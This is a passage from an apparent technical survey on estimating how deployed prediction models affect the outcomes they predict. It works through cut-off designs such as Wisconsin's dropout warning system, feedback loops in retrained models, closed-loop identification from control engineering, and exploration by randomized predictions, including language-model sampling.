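Many lenders sort applicants into a few risk bands and set one interest rate for each, so the prediction is constant within a band and jumps at its edge. Proposition 6 of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues uses this pattern to separate the two effects. It assumes that g is separable, the inputs are continuous, their direct effect is smooth, and the prediction takes at least two distinct values. Within a band, the prediction is the same, so any change in the outcome as x changes must be due to x itself, which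 gives the slope of the direct effect. The jump in the outcome at the edge gives the effect of moving from one band's prediction to the next.

Suppose x is an applicant's debt ratio, between 0 and 1, and a model labels everyone with a ratio of 0.5 or more high-risk. The default rate rises steadily from 10% at x = 0 to 20% just below the cut-off, jumps to 26% at the cut-off, and continues at the same slope to 36% at x = 1. If the effects of the label and the debt ratio are separable, the label adds 6 percentage points for everyone. An applicant with a ratio of 1 would then have had a 30% chance of defaulting without the label, although no such applicant ever went without it.

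If the effects are not separable, the analysis reduces to an ordinary regression discontinuity design, and the 6 points apply only at x = 0.5. Applicants with a ratio of 1 might default 36% of the time with or without the label, because their debts would cause those defaults at any interest rate. The records would look the same as if the effects were separable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise using such estimates for small updates to a model and exploring gradually, because forecasts for a very different model depend more on the assumptions.

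### Experiments with census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on 195,665 records from a 2018 Census Bureau survey of California. They used the real inputs, such as age, education and occupation, but simulated the outcomes so that the true effect of a prediction was known. Each outcome was a linear function of the inputs, plus α times the prediction, plus random noise. They trained one model on the real incomes and used it as the deployed version. They trained another on randomly shuffled incomes and used it as a new version, whose predictions were very different. They fitted models to data from the first version and measured their error on data from the second, repeating each experiment with ten random seeds.

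When the deployed version was linear and deterministic, adding its prediction as a feature made the results worse. The model fitted with that feature attributed everything to the prediction and returned (1 + α)·ŷ, while the model fitted without it returned 1 + α times the direct effect of the inputs. When a new version replaces the deployed one, the first model's error, apart from noise, is the full difference between the two versions' predictions, whatever α is. The second model's error is only α times that difference, so at α = 0.5, naively adding the prediction as a feature doubles the error.

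The harm disappeared when the deployed version included quadratic terms, rounded its predictions to four distinct values, or added random noise to them. In each case, the model that used the prediction did about as well under the new version as a model trained on the new version's own data. In another experiment, a neural network with three hidden units generated the direct effect, and α was 0.5. Using the prediction clearly helped once the deployed network had more than three hidden units.

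These successes give only limited support to the route that relies on complexity, because the simulated direct effect was designed to be simpler than the curves that the deployed versions had learned from real incomes. In a real deployment, a curve that the model has learned from outcomes is probably present in the direct effect too.

They also tried a case where the assumed form was wrong. The outcome copied the prediction with probability p and otherwise equalled the person's original label. On two census tasks and a credit-scoring dataset, including the prediction usually still helped. At p = 0.5, accuracy stayed close to the baseline until the new version's predictions were nearly unrelated to the old one's. When p was very small, leaving the prediction out was slightly better, because the prediction's accuracy showed up in the fitted model as influence.

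### A cut-off in Wisconsin schools

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, applied a cut-off design to Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The system used more than 40 features to estimate each pupil's probability of finishing high school on time, and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors used the labels to decide which pupils to look at first. The study covers about 215,000 pupils who received a score in eighth grade and whose graduation outcome is on record.

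The high-risk label is meant to bring pupils to a counsellor's attention and so make them more likely to graduate. Yet fewer than 70% of the pupils with that label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with a moderate label and nearly 97% of those with a low one. A naive comparison of these rates would suggest that the high-risk label does serious harm.

The system calculated a range around each pupil's predicted probability, extending about 0.03 either way for nearly everyone, and compared it with a cut-off of 0.785. It labelled a pupil high-risk if the top of the range was below the cut-off, and low-risk if the bottom was above it. The high-risk label therefore applied to predicted probabilities below about 0.755. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose range had its top within 0.01 of the cut-off. They fitted a straight line on each side and measured the gap between the lines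 at the cut-off. They included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Pupils on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds, and their scores did not bunch on one side of the cut-off, so the comparison seems fair. But the estimate for the high-risk label is imprecise and rests on fewer than 1% of the pupils in the data. It falls to 2.4 points when the width of the window doubles and rises to 5.7 when it halves, and all three intervals include zero. Perdomo and colleagues nevertheless consider the result insensitive to the window's width.

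The estimate also does not show what kind of help made any difference. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and nobody systematically recorded what they did in response. The treatment is therefore the label combined with whatever each school did about it.

Chance may enter through a model's inputs as well as at a cut-off. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that a model often uses a noisy measurement, such as a test score, in place of the ability that affects the outcome. A lucky guess in the test raises the prediction without raising the ability, so pupils of equal ability get different predictions. To use this variation, an analyst needs outside information about how noisy the measurement is.

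### Cut-offs with many inputs

The Wisconsin labels depend on a single number with a published cut-off. Other systems decide whom to approve using a complicated function of many inputs, and the boundary between approval and refusal may be hard to write down. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, give a method that only requires the analyst to be able to run the algorithm. For each person, the analyst generates many slightly altered copies of the inputs, runs the algorithm on each, and records the share that it approves. As the alterations shrink towards zero, this share approaches what they call the approximate propensity score.

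For a deterministic algorithm, the ordinary propensity is always 0 or 1. The approximate score is also 0 or 1 for anyone well inside the approved or refused region, since small changes to their inputs don't change the decision. On a smooth boundary, it is ½, because half of such changes lead to approval and half to refusal. Narita and Yata prove that the average effect of the algorithm's recommendation at a point is identifiable if the approximate score there is strictly between 0 and 1 and average outcomes vary continuously. They also prove that the average effect over a region is identifiable only if the score is strictly between 0 and 1 almost everywhere in the region.

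Narita and Yata conclude that data from almost every algorithm identify some causal effect. Their conclusion is compatible with Proposition 3, which concerns the effect of every prediction on every person. At the boundary, people with almost the same inputs get different decisions, so continuity takes the place of positivity. But the boundary of a deterministic algorithm has no volume, so without further assumptions the method does not identify an average effect over any region, however small.

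To estimate the effect, the analyst keeps only people whose altered copies get mixed decisions and adjusts for the share approved. Larger alterations bring in more people, which reduces random error, but they increase bias because the people compared are less alike. In simulations with 10,000 people and 100 inputs, about 1% received random recommendations and the rest received recommendations from a deterministic rule based on a random forest. For several sizes of alteration, adding people near the rule's boundary gave more accurate estimates than using the randomized group alone.

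Narita and Yata applied the method to American hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. A fixed rule determined which hospitals qualified as "safety net hospitals" for a share of $10 billion in relief, and qualifying raised a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average. In a simple regression, each extra $1 million was associated with 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. When they adjusted for the approximate score, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients per $1 million, and they conclude that the money had little or no effect. The rule selected hospitals that already differed from the others, so the simple regression mostly measured those differences.

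For a lender, the same calculation would require a saved copy of the model version that made the decisions. The decisions would also have to jump at some score. If the interest rate rises smoothly with the score, there is no boundary, and small changes to the inputs produce only small changes in the rate.

### From the cut-off to a new version

An effect estimated at the cut-off is most useful for deciding whether to move the cut-off slightly. If Wisconsin had raised its cut-off from 0.785 to 0.79, the pupils whose labels changed would have been much like those in the study. A new version with different features or a different training set can relabel pupils far from the old cut-off, and the design gives no information about them.

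Perdomo and colleagues compare the system with a replacement, a model they trained using only features of schools and districts. The 11% of pupils this model ranked as most at risk had an average graduation rate of 68%. The rate was 61% for the group chosen by a model that also used individual features. The researchers argue that helping either group would raise the state's graduation rate equally, since pupils in both have plenty of room to improve. This assumes that help is equally effective for both groups, which the cut-off estimate can't confirm because it comes from pupils with a predicted probability of about 0.755. The two models also select different kinds of pupils, and those chosen by the school-based model had better attendance and higher test scores.

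Replacing a model version for everyone can also change how people affect one another. Suppose counsellors have a fixed number of hours, and a high-risk label moves some of that time from pupils just above the cut-off to pupils just below it. If this raises graduation by 2.4 points below the cut-off and lowers it by 2.4 points above, the measured gap is 4.8 points, but the number of graduates doesn't change. Labelling every pupil high-risk would then achieve nothing, because nobody would have priority.

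Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(f = f_new)] need not equal E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(Ŷᵢ = f_new(x))] when people influence each other. The first expression changes everyone's predictions, while the second changes only person i's. In one of their examples, a person's outcome depends on their own prediction with strength α and on their neighbours' average prediction with a smaller strength, β. Changing one person's prediction measures only α. If neighbours are so alike that their average prediction always equals the person's own, a model fitted to data from a full deployment recovers α + β, which is the correct value for another full deployment if neighbours remain just as alike. The data must still satisfy one of the conditions for identification. Comparing two classmates on either side of a cut-off would miss β because they have the same neighbours.

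Experiments that assign whole schools come closer to measuring the effect of deployment. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, which randomly assigned about half the schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly lower chronic absence but no detectable difference in the other outcomes, such as suspensions. The trial compared having a system with not having one, rather than comparing two versions of the same system.

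Wisconsin did have several versions of its model, because the education department trained a new one every year on the five most recent groups of pupils with known outcomes. Pupils with the same features could therefore receive different scores in different years. Perdomo and colleagues used this variation to try predicting from predictions, training one model on the pupils' features and another on the features plus the system's scores and labels. Both had a squared error of 0.052 on new data, so they found no sign that the system's output affected graduation. They caution that the yearly changes may not have been random enough to provide positivity, in which case the test could have missed a real effect.

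## Can a series of retrained versions reveal the effect without an experiment?

Wisconsin's yearly retraining sometimes gave different scores to pupils with the same features. A lender's retraining history can provide the same kind of variation, but between whole model versions, if different versions sometimes follow the same default rate. This never happens in the linear loop, where the rule u = 0.5x makes each version depend only on the latest default rate. It can happen when the retraining rule has memory, so that each new version also depends on the previous one.

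### A rule with memory

Suppose the lender changes its rule to

uₜ = 0.5·xₜ + 0.5·uₜ₋₁

Substituting this into xₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + b·uₜ₋₁ + ξₜ gives

xₜ = (a + 0.5b)·xₜ₋₁ + 0.5b·uₜ₋₂ + ξₜ

The world with feedback (a = 0.5, b = 0.4) now predicts 0.7·xₜ₋₁ + 0.2·uₜ₋₂, while the world without feedback (a = 0.7, b = 0) still predicts 0.7·xₜ₋₁. The lender can tell them apart by comparing months that had the same default rate but followed different versions:

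| Previous u | u after x = 10 | Expected next x with feedback | Expected next x without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 2.8 = 7.8 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 3.6 = 8.6 | 7 |

The rule is still deterministic, and the full history still sets the version. But in these equations, anything older than last month affects the next default rate only through xₜ₋₁ and uₜ₋₁, so the lender has to adjust only for xₜ₋₁. The same xₜ₋₁ occurs with many values of uₜ₋₁.

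A developer who updates an existing model instead of fitting a new one creates this kind of memory. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a platform that decides how many adverts to show a user from the number the user clicks. If each round of training takes one step of gradient descent, which nudges the model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error, the rule becomes

uₜ = (1 − k)·uₜ₋₁ + k·xₜ

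where k depends on the size of the step. With k = 0.5, this is the lender's new rule. With k = 1, the model fits the latest data completely, the old version drops out, and the variation disappears.

How precisely the lender can estimate b depends on how much u varies among months with the same x. With independent shocks, the standard error after n rounds is roughly

(spread of the shocks) ÷ (spread of u at a given x × √n)

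In the world with feedback, the spread of u at a given x is 0.48 times that of the shocks. The standard error of b is then about 0.29 after a year of weekly retraining, which is too large to distinguish b = 0.4 from zero, and about 0.10 after 400 weeks. If the coefficient on the old version were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the standard error would still be about 1.9 after 400 weeks.

### Why two shocks are enough

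Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their equations xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ and uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁), in which the four functions need not be linear. They assume that the system is Markov, meaning that only the most recent period matters directly. They also assume that it is additive, meaning that past data, the platform's action and the shock contribute separately, so an action has the same effect whatever the state of the data. They defend the Markov assumption by pointing out that platforms retrain constantly on fresh data, and that an analyst can include lasting habits in x. They say that their general result extends to systems without additivity.

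The platform's action must also be responsive. Roughly, this means that the part of the action carried over from the previous period can take any value, depending on that period's data, and varies smoothly with the data. A rule without memory fails because it carries nothing over. Strictly speaking, a rule with a legal cap on interest rates fails too, and data collected under the cap can't show what higher rates would do. Someone who knows how the platform works can check responsiveness directly, which is an advantage over assuming positivity.

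Given these conditions and independent shocks, the effect is identifiable if shocks hit the data in each of the two periods before the outcome and can push the data to any value. In the lender's loop, January's shock changes January's default rate, which changes January's version, and part of that change carries over into February's version. February's shock then changes February's default rate separately. Any default rate can therefore occur with any version in February, and the March data show what follows each combination.

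With one shock, the model version and the default rate generally move together. If the system was at rest until February, February's version depends only on February's default rate. If the only shock was in January, February's version and default rate are both functions of January's default rate. The 2023 version of the paper claimed that a single shock could fail to identify the effect no matter what the function r is. The 2024 version claims this only for some choices of r.

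If all four functions are linear, an analyst can identify the effect from one shock by observing more periods. Suppose a shock raises x from 0 to 10 in January, and u becomes 5. In February, x is 7 with or without feedback, and u becomes 3.5 + 2.5 = 6. In March, x averages 5.9 with feedback and 4.9 without. If the analyst has only the February and March figures from the world with feedback, she knows that 7a + 6b = 5.9, but a = 0.843 and b = 0 would satisfy that equation. The January figures add the equation 10a + 5b = 7, and the only solution to both is a = 0.5 and b = 0.4.

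The two-stage estimator of Cheng and colleagues does this calculation with noisy data. It first uses January's data to estimate how u depends on x (0.5) and how the next x depends on x (0.7). In February, x was 7, so the predicted values are 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 for February's u and 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 for March's x. The actual values were 6 and 5.9, which are 2.5 and 1 higher. The effect is 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4.

They also bound the estimator's error. For a single x and u with normally distributed shocks, the average squared error is at most

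ρ²·σ₂² ÷ ((n − 2)·σ₁²)

where n is the number of independent histories, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the first and second shocks, and ρ is the size of a + 0.5b divided by the strength of the carry-over. For the lender, ρ is 0.7 ÷ 0.25 = 2.8. With 100 histories and equal shocks, the typical error is at most 0.28, and doubling the first shock halves that bound. The bound leaves out noise in the final period, so real errors could be larger.

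The need for independent histories is a serious limitation. A platform that chooses recommendations for each user separately may have thousands of histories, one per user, but a lender with one model and one market has only one. The lender has to treat successive stretches of that history as separate samples, as Cheng and colleagues do in their experiments.

With many kinds of data and many actions, one month of carry-over may not be enough to make every combination of data and actions possible. Cheng and colleagues simulated a system with 100 measures of consumption and 100 platform actions, but the actions responded to the data in only 80 independent directions. Some combinations were still impossible in the second period. By the third, carry-over had spread the shocks enough to make them all possible.

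### The same problem in factories and ships

Control engineers had studied this problem decades earlier. They wanted to learn how a machine responds to its controls, but switching off the automatic controller for an experiment could be dangerous or stop production. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, survey the available methods. One of their examples is the linear loop in different notation, and they too point out that knowing the controller's rule does not help.

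They also warn that some common methods give a meaningless answer. A method that measures only the correlation between input and output, without specifying which comes first, recovers the inverse of the controller. For the lender's original rule, comparing each month's default rate with the u set in response to it gives a slope of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, whatever effect interest rates have.

For a fixed, linear controller with no noise and no outside signal, Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Broadly, either the controller must be complex enough, for example by using enough past values, or the machine must respond with a long enough delay. A delay could help the lender even without memory in its rule. If higher interest rates take an extra month to cause defaults,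 then

xₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + b·uₜ₋₂ + ξₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + 0.5b·xₜ₋₂ + ξₜ

so the influence of last month's default rate gives a, and that of the month before gives b.

Another solution is to switch between controllers. Suppose the lender uses u = 0.5x for a while and then u = 0.25x. In the world with feedback, the share of x that carries over to the next month falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Without feedback, it stays at 0.7. Dividing the fall of 0.1 by the 0.25 reduction in the controller's coefficient gives b = 0.4. A lender that has changed its training method may already have such data. The comparison is valid only if borrowers' behaviour stayed the same and the lender did not change its method in response to a change in the market. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.3 even after 200 weeks under each controller.

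Gustavsson and colleagues show that the number of controllers needed, meaning rules for setting the inputs, is at least one plus the ratio of inputs to outputs. A lender that sets one interest rate adjustment and records one default rate needs at least two rules. A lender that sets six separate adjustments but records only one overall default rate would need at least seven.

Feedback does not necessarily make estimates less precise. Gustavsson and colleagues compare two experiments on a supertanker, one lasting 78 minutes without automatic steering and one lasting 59 minutes with it. The resulting models were similar in content and precision, although the ship's heading varied only a quarter as much in the second experiment. But in that experiment the engineers also deliberately disturbed the rudder to make sure that the effect was identifiable, rather than relying on natural variation alone.

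Their survey also contains a warning for anyone who does. Records from a loop with a fixed, noise-free linear controller can't show afterwards whether the conditions for identification held. The lender's rule with memory illustrates the difficulty. The world with feedback produces exactly the same data as

xₜ = 0.7·xₜ₋₁ + 0.2·uₜ₋₂ + ξₜ

in which the newest version has no effect and the one before it has a delayed effect of 0.2. After a long enough history, it also produces the same data as

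xₜ = 0.7·xₜ₋₁ + 0.1·xₜ₋₂ + 0.05·xₜ₋₃ + 0.025·xₜ₋₄ + … + ξₜ

in which no version ever has any effect, and old defaults have a direct influence that halves every month. The Markov assumption excludes both alternatives, and without it the memory in the rule identifies nothing. For a lender, whose borrowers may stay in debt for years, it is a strong assumption.

### How much of the past to adjust for

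Adjusting for more of the past is an obvious precaution, but it gradually removes the variation that makes identification possible. Cheng and colleagues show this with records of avocado sales in two US regions from 2015 to 2018. They treated price as the action and quantity sold as the outcome, divided both into high and low, and then grouped the records by the pattern of sales over the previous one to nine periods.

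| Past periods in the adjustment | Sales patterns that occurred | Share of data in patterns with no high price | Share of data in patterns with no low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 31 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 7 | 89 | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 145 | 25.9% | 19.7% |

Adjusting for one period gives an estimate that high prices reduce sales by about 15%, and adjusting for three gives almost the same answer. With five or more, the effect can't be calculated because some sales patterns never occurred with a high price. The paper concludes that adjusting for one period models reality accurately. The evidence for this is limited, since the true effect is unknown and the one-period and three-period estimates could share the same bias. Dividing sales into only two levels also makes it easier to observe every combination of sales pattern and price, but it doesn't remove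 any confounding within a level.

A simulated recommender provides a better test because the researchers know its rules. It recommended items on four topics to 2,000 users, who rated an item one point higher if they had received the same topic within their last three recommendations. Cheng and colleagues estimated the average rating one user would give if the system recommended a particular topic. Adjusting for the last three periods was correct, but after 751 rounds some of the cells this required had no data. Adjusting for only one period gave an estimate of 4.74 for a system retrained every round, close to the 4.76 they calculated from the simulator's rules. They report a larger gap for a version of the recommender that was never retrained.

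They also tested the estimators on 256 simulated histories that violated the Markov assumption, because data and actions from one period further back also had direct effects. The two-stage estimator ignores those effects. Double machine learning subtracts from both the treatment and the outcome whatever the recorded past predicts, then relates what is left. When the extra effects were no stronger than the main ones, the two-stage estimator had the smaller error in systems with 8 or more variables. When they were at least ten times stronger, it needed about 77 variables to have the smaller error. So a false Markov assumption may do less harm than a shortage of data, though a longer history reduces only the error from the shortage, not the bias from the false assumption.

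### When the past acts only through the model

If the lender sees a fresh group of unconnected applicants every month, past defaults may have no direct influence at all, so a = 0. This is the stateless case that Perdomo and colleagues assume. History then no longer confounds the effect, and the lender can simply compare months with different versions. The original rule without memory is enough, because

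xₜ = 0.5b·xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

and doubling the slope gives b. Gustavsson and colleagues make the same point about their version of the loop, where knowing a makes b identifiable.

For b = 0.4, the slope is 0.2. Its standard error with n versions is approximately √((1 − 0.2²) ÷ n), which is 0.14 for 50 versions and 0.05 for 400. The standard error of b is twice as large, at 0.28 and 0.10. Larger shocks would not reduce these errors, because they increase the noise in the outcomes and the variation between versions in the same proportion.

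All of this depends on a being zero. If a = 0.2 and b = 0, the slope is also 0.2, so the data would be the same.

### Drift and unrecorded causes

Both routes to identification assume that the system itself does not change. Suppose the past has no direct influence and the model has no effect, but the economy is weaker for the first 200 weeks than for the next 200. The default rate is above its overall average by half the standard deviation of the shocks in the first period, and below it by the same amount in the second. High default rates then tend to follow high ones, with a slope of 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2. The lender would again conclude that b = 0.4. Retraining for longer makes the estimate more precise, but also gives the system more time to drift.

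Unrecorded causes that last for several months create a similar problem. Suppose the lender uses the rule with memory, a = 0.5 and b = 0, and 40% of each month's shock carries over into the next, as the effects of a factory closure might. A regression on the last default rate and the last version would give b = −0.36, however long the history, and the lender would wrongly conclude that raising interest rates prevents defaults. The error arises because the last version reflects earlier default rates, which help predict the lingering shock. The estimate of b reflects this correlation rather than any effect of the version.

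Cheng and colleagues show that their general result holds if the average shock in the outcome period is the same whatever the preceding data and action were, which is a weaker condition than full independence. The factory closure violates even this condition. The condition would also fail if a manager tightened the model after hearing about the closure and nobody recorded the reason.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that auditors look at periods just after unexpected news or economic shocks, when the data vary most. Such periods are useful only if the event changed how much people consume or borrow without changing how they respond to the platform, and a recession may change both.

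### Near a stable point

Retraining that converges can also leave little variation to learn from, because successive versions differ less and less. In the biased-coin example of Perdomo and colleagues, retraining turns θ into μ + εθ, and the versions were 0, 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. The first two changes are enough to find ε, the strength of the model's influence, which is (0.24 − 0.2) ÷ (0.2 − 0) = 0.2. If each round uses 10,000 coin flips and μ stays constant, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.03.

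Once retraining has converged, successive versions differ only because of sampling noise. An analyst can still check whether a slightly high version tends to precede another, but 50 such rounds give a standard error of about 0.14, and matching the precision of the first two changes would take nearly 1,000. A million flips per round would reduce the standard error from those early changes to about 0.003 but leave the one from the converged rounds at 0.14, because the results would be less noisy but the versions would also vary less.

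Rounds near the stable point also cover a narrow range. With 10,000 flips, nearly all the versions would lie between 0.235 and 0.265. We could not learn from them how the coin would respond to a version of 0.5 unless we knew that the response was a straight line. A lender that replaces its model only when the new one is clearly better may see no variation at all. The most informative records are therefore often the oldest, from the months before and after the first deployment, and the lender may no longer have them.

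### Seeds, failed jobs and outages

Randomness in training can make versions vary even when the rule has no memory. Training often uses random numbers, for example to set a network's initial parameters or to shuffle the data. A seed determines these numbers, so different seeds can produce different versions from the same history. If the lender draws a new seed each time, the seed is unrelated to the economy, and positivity holds for every version that some seed could produce. If the lender always uses the same seed, retraining is deterministic again. Picking the best of several seeds does no harm as long as the choice depends only on recorded data.

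But seeds may have little effect on u. If the spread of that effect is a tenth of the spread of the shocks, the standard error of b is 0.5 after 400 versions, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 10,000 versions, or about 190 years of weekly retraining. To get more variation, the lender would have to add noise on purpose. Seeds may be more useful for studying single predictions, since two versions with the same average interest rate can still make different predictions for the same applicant.

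A failed retraining job leaves the old version in place for another round. This resembles the engineers' switch between controllers, because the same default rate can precede either a new version or the old one. If one job in twenty fails at random in the loop with feedback, the standard error of b is more than 1 after a year and about 0.4 after 400 weeks. But failures are often not random. A surge of applications before a holiday could crash the training job and also bring in borrowers who are more likely to default. The lender's logs may help distinguish failures caused by unusual data from those caused by a fault in an unrelated server, which are better evidence.

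Service outages allow a comparison between using the model and not using it, but not between one version and another. While the model is unavailable, a lender might offer every applicant a standard rate. A six-hour outage affects less than 1% of a month's applicants, so it may reveal how the rate affects those borrowers, but it has almost no influence on the next month's training data. Outages caused by heavy demand raise the same concern as failed jobs, since people who apply at busy times may differ from everyone else.

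## What does deliberate exploration identify, and what does it cost?

A lender can explore by deliberately varying its predictions or its model versions to learn their effects, rather than waiting for outages or failed jobs to vary them. If a random number generator decides the variation, nothing in the economy can cause both the variation and the defaults that follow. What the lender learns depends on whether it varies single predictions or whole versions. Either way, some borrowers get a different interest rate from the one the lender thought best.

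### Noise on single predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes a way to detect whether a search engine's predictor is influencing its own later predictions. In the paper's example, a classifier scores how newsworthy web pages are, based partly on how often people click on them. If the search engine features high-scoring pages, those pages get more clicks and their scores rise further. Engineers who knew every route for this feedback could switch each one off and see what changed. But in a large company, many systems use each other's outputs, and it may be unclear how they should behave without the predictor. Wager and colleagues therefore leave the predictor running and add a little random noise to each prediction before publishing it.

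Let ŷₜ be the model's prediction for one item, νₜ the noise added to it, and y⁰ₜ₊₁ the next prediction the model would make if it had never published any. If feedback is linear with strength β, then

ŷₜ₊₁ = y⁰ₜ₊₁ + β·(ŷₜ + νₜ)

A regression of each prediction on the previous one would not give β, because a page that is newsworthy today is usually newsworthy tomorrow anyway. But the noise is independent of everything else on the right-hand side. The slope from regressing the next prediction on the noise alone is therefore an estimate of β:

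β̂ = Cov(ŷₜ₊₁, νₜ) ÷ Var(νₜ)

Everything in ŷₜ₊₁ except β·νₜ acts as random error in this regression. By the usual formula for the variance of a slope, with n items,

Var(β̂) ≈ (natural variance of the next prediction) ÷ (n × variance of the noise)

Part of the natural variance is predictable from today's prediction, and Wager and colleagues show that subtracting that part first makes the estimate more precise.

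The same method works for the linear loop. Imagine that 10,000 borrowers each have a separate loop, in which x is the borrower's arrears and u the adjustment to their interest rate. The lender sets u = 0.5x + ν, so in the world with feedback

xₜ = 0.7·xₜ₋₁ + 0.4·νₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

The coefficient on the noise is b, which would be zero in the world without feedback. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of b after one period with 10,000 borrowers is 1 ÷ (0.1 × √10,000) = 0.1. This calculation subtracts the part of xₜ that xₜ₋₁ predicts. Without this subtraction, the natural variance would be 1.96 instead of 1, and the same precision would take about 19,600 borrowers.

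### From small changes to a whole curve

Feedback may not be linear. A page might gain clicks only when its score passes the threshold for being featured, for example. Wager and colleagues allow for this by replacing β with an unknown function f:

ŷₜ₊₁ = y⁰ₜ₊₁ + f(ŷₜ + νₜ)

They first estimate the average next prediction for items with the same ŷₜ, then subtract it. The natural trend cancels on average, leaving

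f(ŷₜ + νₜ) − (average of f(ŷₜ + ν) over the noise) + error

This shows how f changes around 0.3 for items with predictions near 0.3, and around 0.8 for items with predictions near 0.8. A regression with flexible curves then joins these local changes into one function.

Joining the local estimates into one curve requires feedback to be additive, meaning that a published score has the same effect whatever the item would have scored without feedback. Suppose a lender wants to know what would happen if it gave a risk score of 0.3 to applicants it now scores at 0.8. If the noise is small, nearly all the evidence about scores near 0.3 comes from applicants who are fairly safe. If risky applicants respond differently, the curve is wrong for them. Normally distributed noise gives every score a non-zero probability density, so positivity formally holds, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves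 a score by 0.5 or more only about once in 1.7 million predictions.

The method also cannot identify the overall level of feedback. Adding 5 to f everywhere would leave all the differences unchanged, so Wager and colleagues set the average to zero by convention. The noise lets them estimate what happens when a prediction changes, but not what would happen if the system published no predictions.

### A pilot with simulated feedback

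Wager and colleagues tried the method on about 100,000 log records from a logistic regression classifier in use at a search engine. They fitted the model on half the records and used the other half to simulate feedback over five periods, with noise of spread 0.1 on the log-odds scale. They created the feedback themselves with about six rules. A typical rule increased a feature by a random amount if it was already high and the published prediction was above zero.

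These rules were not additive, so no single function f could describe them exactly. The estimated curve still had roughly the shape of the best additive approximation, including a jump at zero, although the researchers had specified where a jump could occur. The pilot shows that the estimator can recover a known effect from realistic data, but because the feedback was simulated, it does not show whether the search engine's predictions really had such an effect.

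Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015) ran a simpler simulation in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* to study how much noise to add. A model made weekly predictions for 100,000 items for a year, and each week they used the noise to estimate the feedback and subtract it. With noise of spread 0.1, the early predictions were about as inaccurate as with no correction, though they improved quickly. A spread of 0.7 worked well, while a spread of 1.3 added more error than the better correction removed. They add that the noise must be kept secret from other engineering teams, because a team with access to the original prediction could act on it directly, and its actions would no longer respond to the noise.

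In both studies, the model's parameters stay fixed while its inputs change. Retraining adds another effect, through the training data, and we can learn almost nothing about it from independent noise. Across 10,000 people, noise with a spread of 0.1 has an average of only about 0.001, so it barely changes the next version of the model. Any change it does cause affects everyone, which leaves no unaffected people for comparison.

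### Weighting by recorded propensities

Some decisions are choices between distinct options, such as a high or a low interest rate. The lender can then randomize the choice and use inverse-propensity weighting to estimate what would have happened under another rule. The estimated average outcome if everyone received option a is

(1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ ÷ pᵢ), summed over the people who received a

where pᵢ is person i's propensity to receive a. A person with a propensity of 0.05 enters the sum one time in twenty but then counts twenty times, so on average each person counts once.

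In the first lender example, none of the 400 applicants with irregular incomes got the low rate. Suppose the lender now gives each of them a 5% chance of getting it, and 20 do. If 4 of those default, the estimate is 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 defaults if all 400 had received the low rate, or 20%. The lender can now estimate a default rate it previously had no data on, but with only 20 loans, the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

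To evaluate a new rule that also makes random choices, the analyst weights each outcome by the new rule's probability of the recorded choice divided by the old rule's probability. This works only if the old rule had some chance of making any choice the new rule might make. It works poorly when the two rules usually choose differently, because a few people with very large weights dominate the result.

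The lender needs to record the propensity when it makes each decision, because the propensity depends on the model version, inputs and randomization settings at that moment, any of which the lender may later overwrite. Assuming a propensity of 10% when it was really 5% would lower the estimate above from 20% to 10%, and collecting more loans would not correct the error. Exploration that adds noise to a score requires recording both the original prediction and the published one.

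### Language models that already randomize

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, with probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and an answer's propensity is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An operator that logs these probabilities has a randomized experiment on single outputs without adding any noise. For example, it could compare how often users ask a follow-up question after short and long answers.

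Many systems truncate the distribution before drawing a token. They may keep only the 50 most probable tokens, or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. An answer that needs an excluded token has a propensity of zero, so its effect can't be estimated from the logs. Truncation also raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens, and the system must record these raised values. If the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.9, a token with an original probability of 0.45 has a propensity of 0.5. A system that always picks the most probable token doesn't randomize.

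Weighting one version's answers can in principle predict how users would respond to another version's, but the weights can become very large. If the new version makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Sampling also leaves the deployed version unchanged, so it shows how one answer affects one user but not how the next training set would differ if everyone had used another version.

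### Random changes to the version

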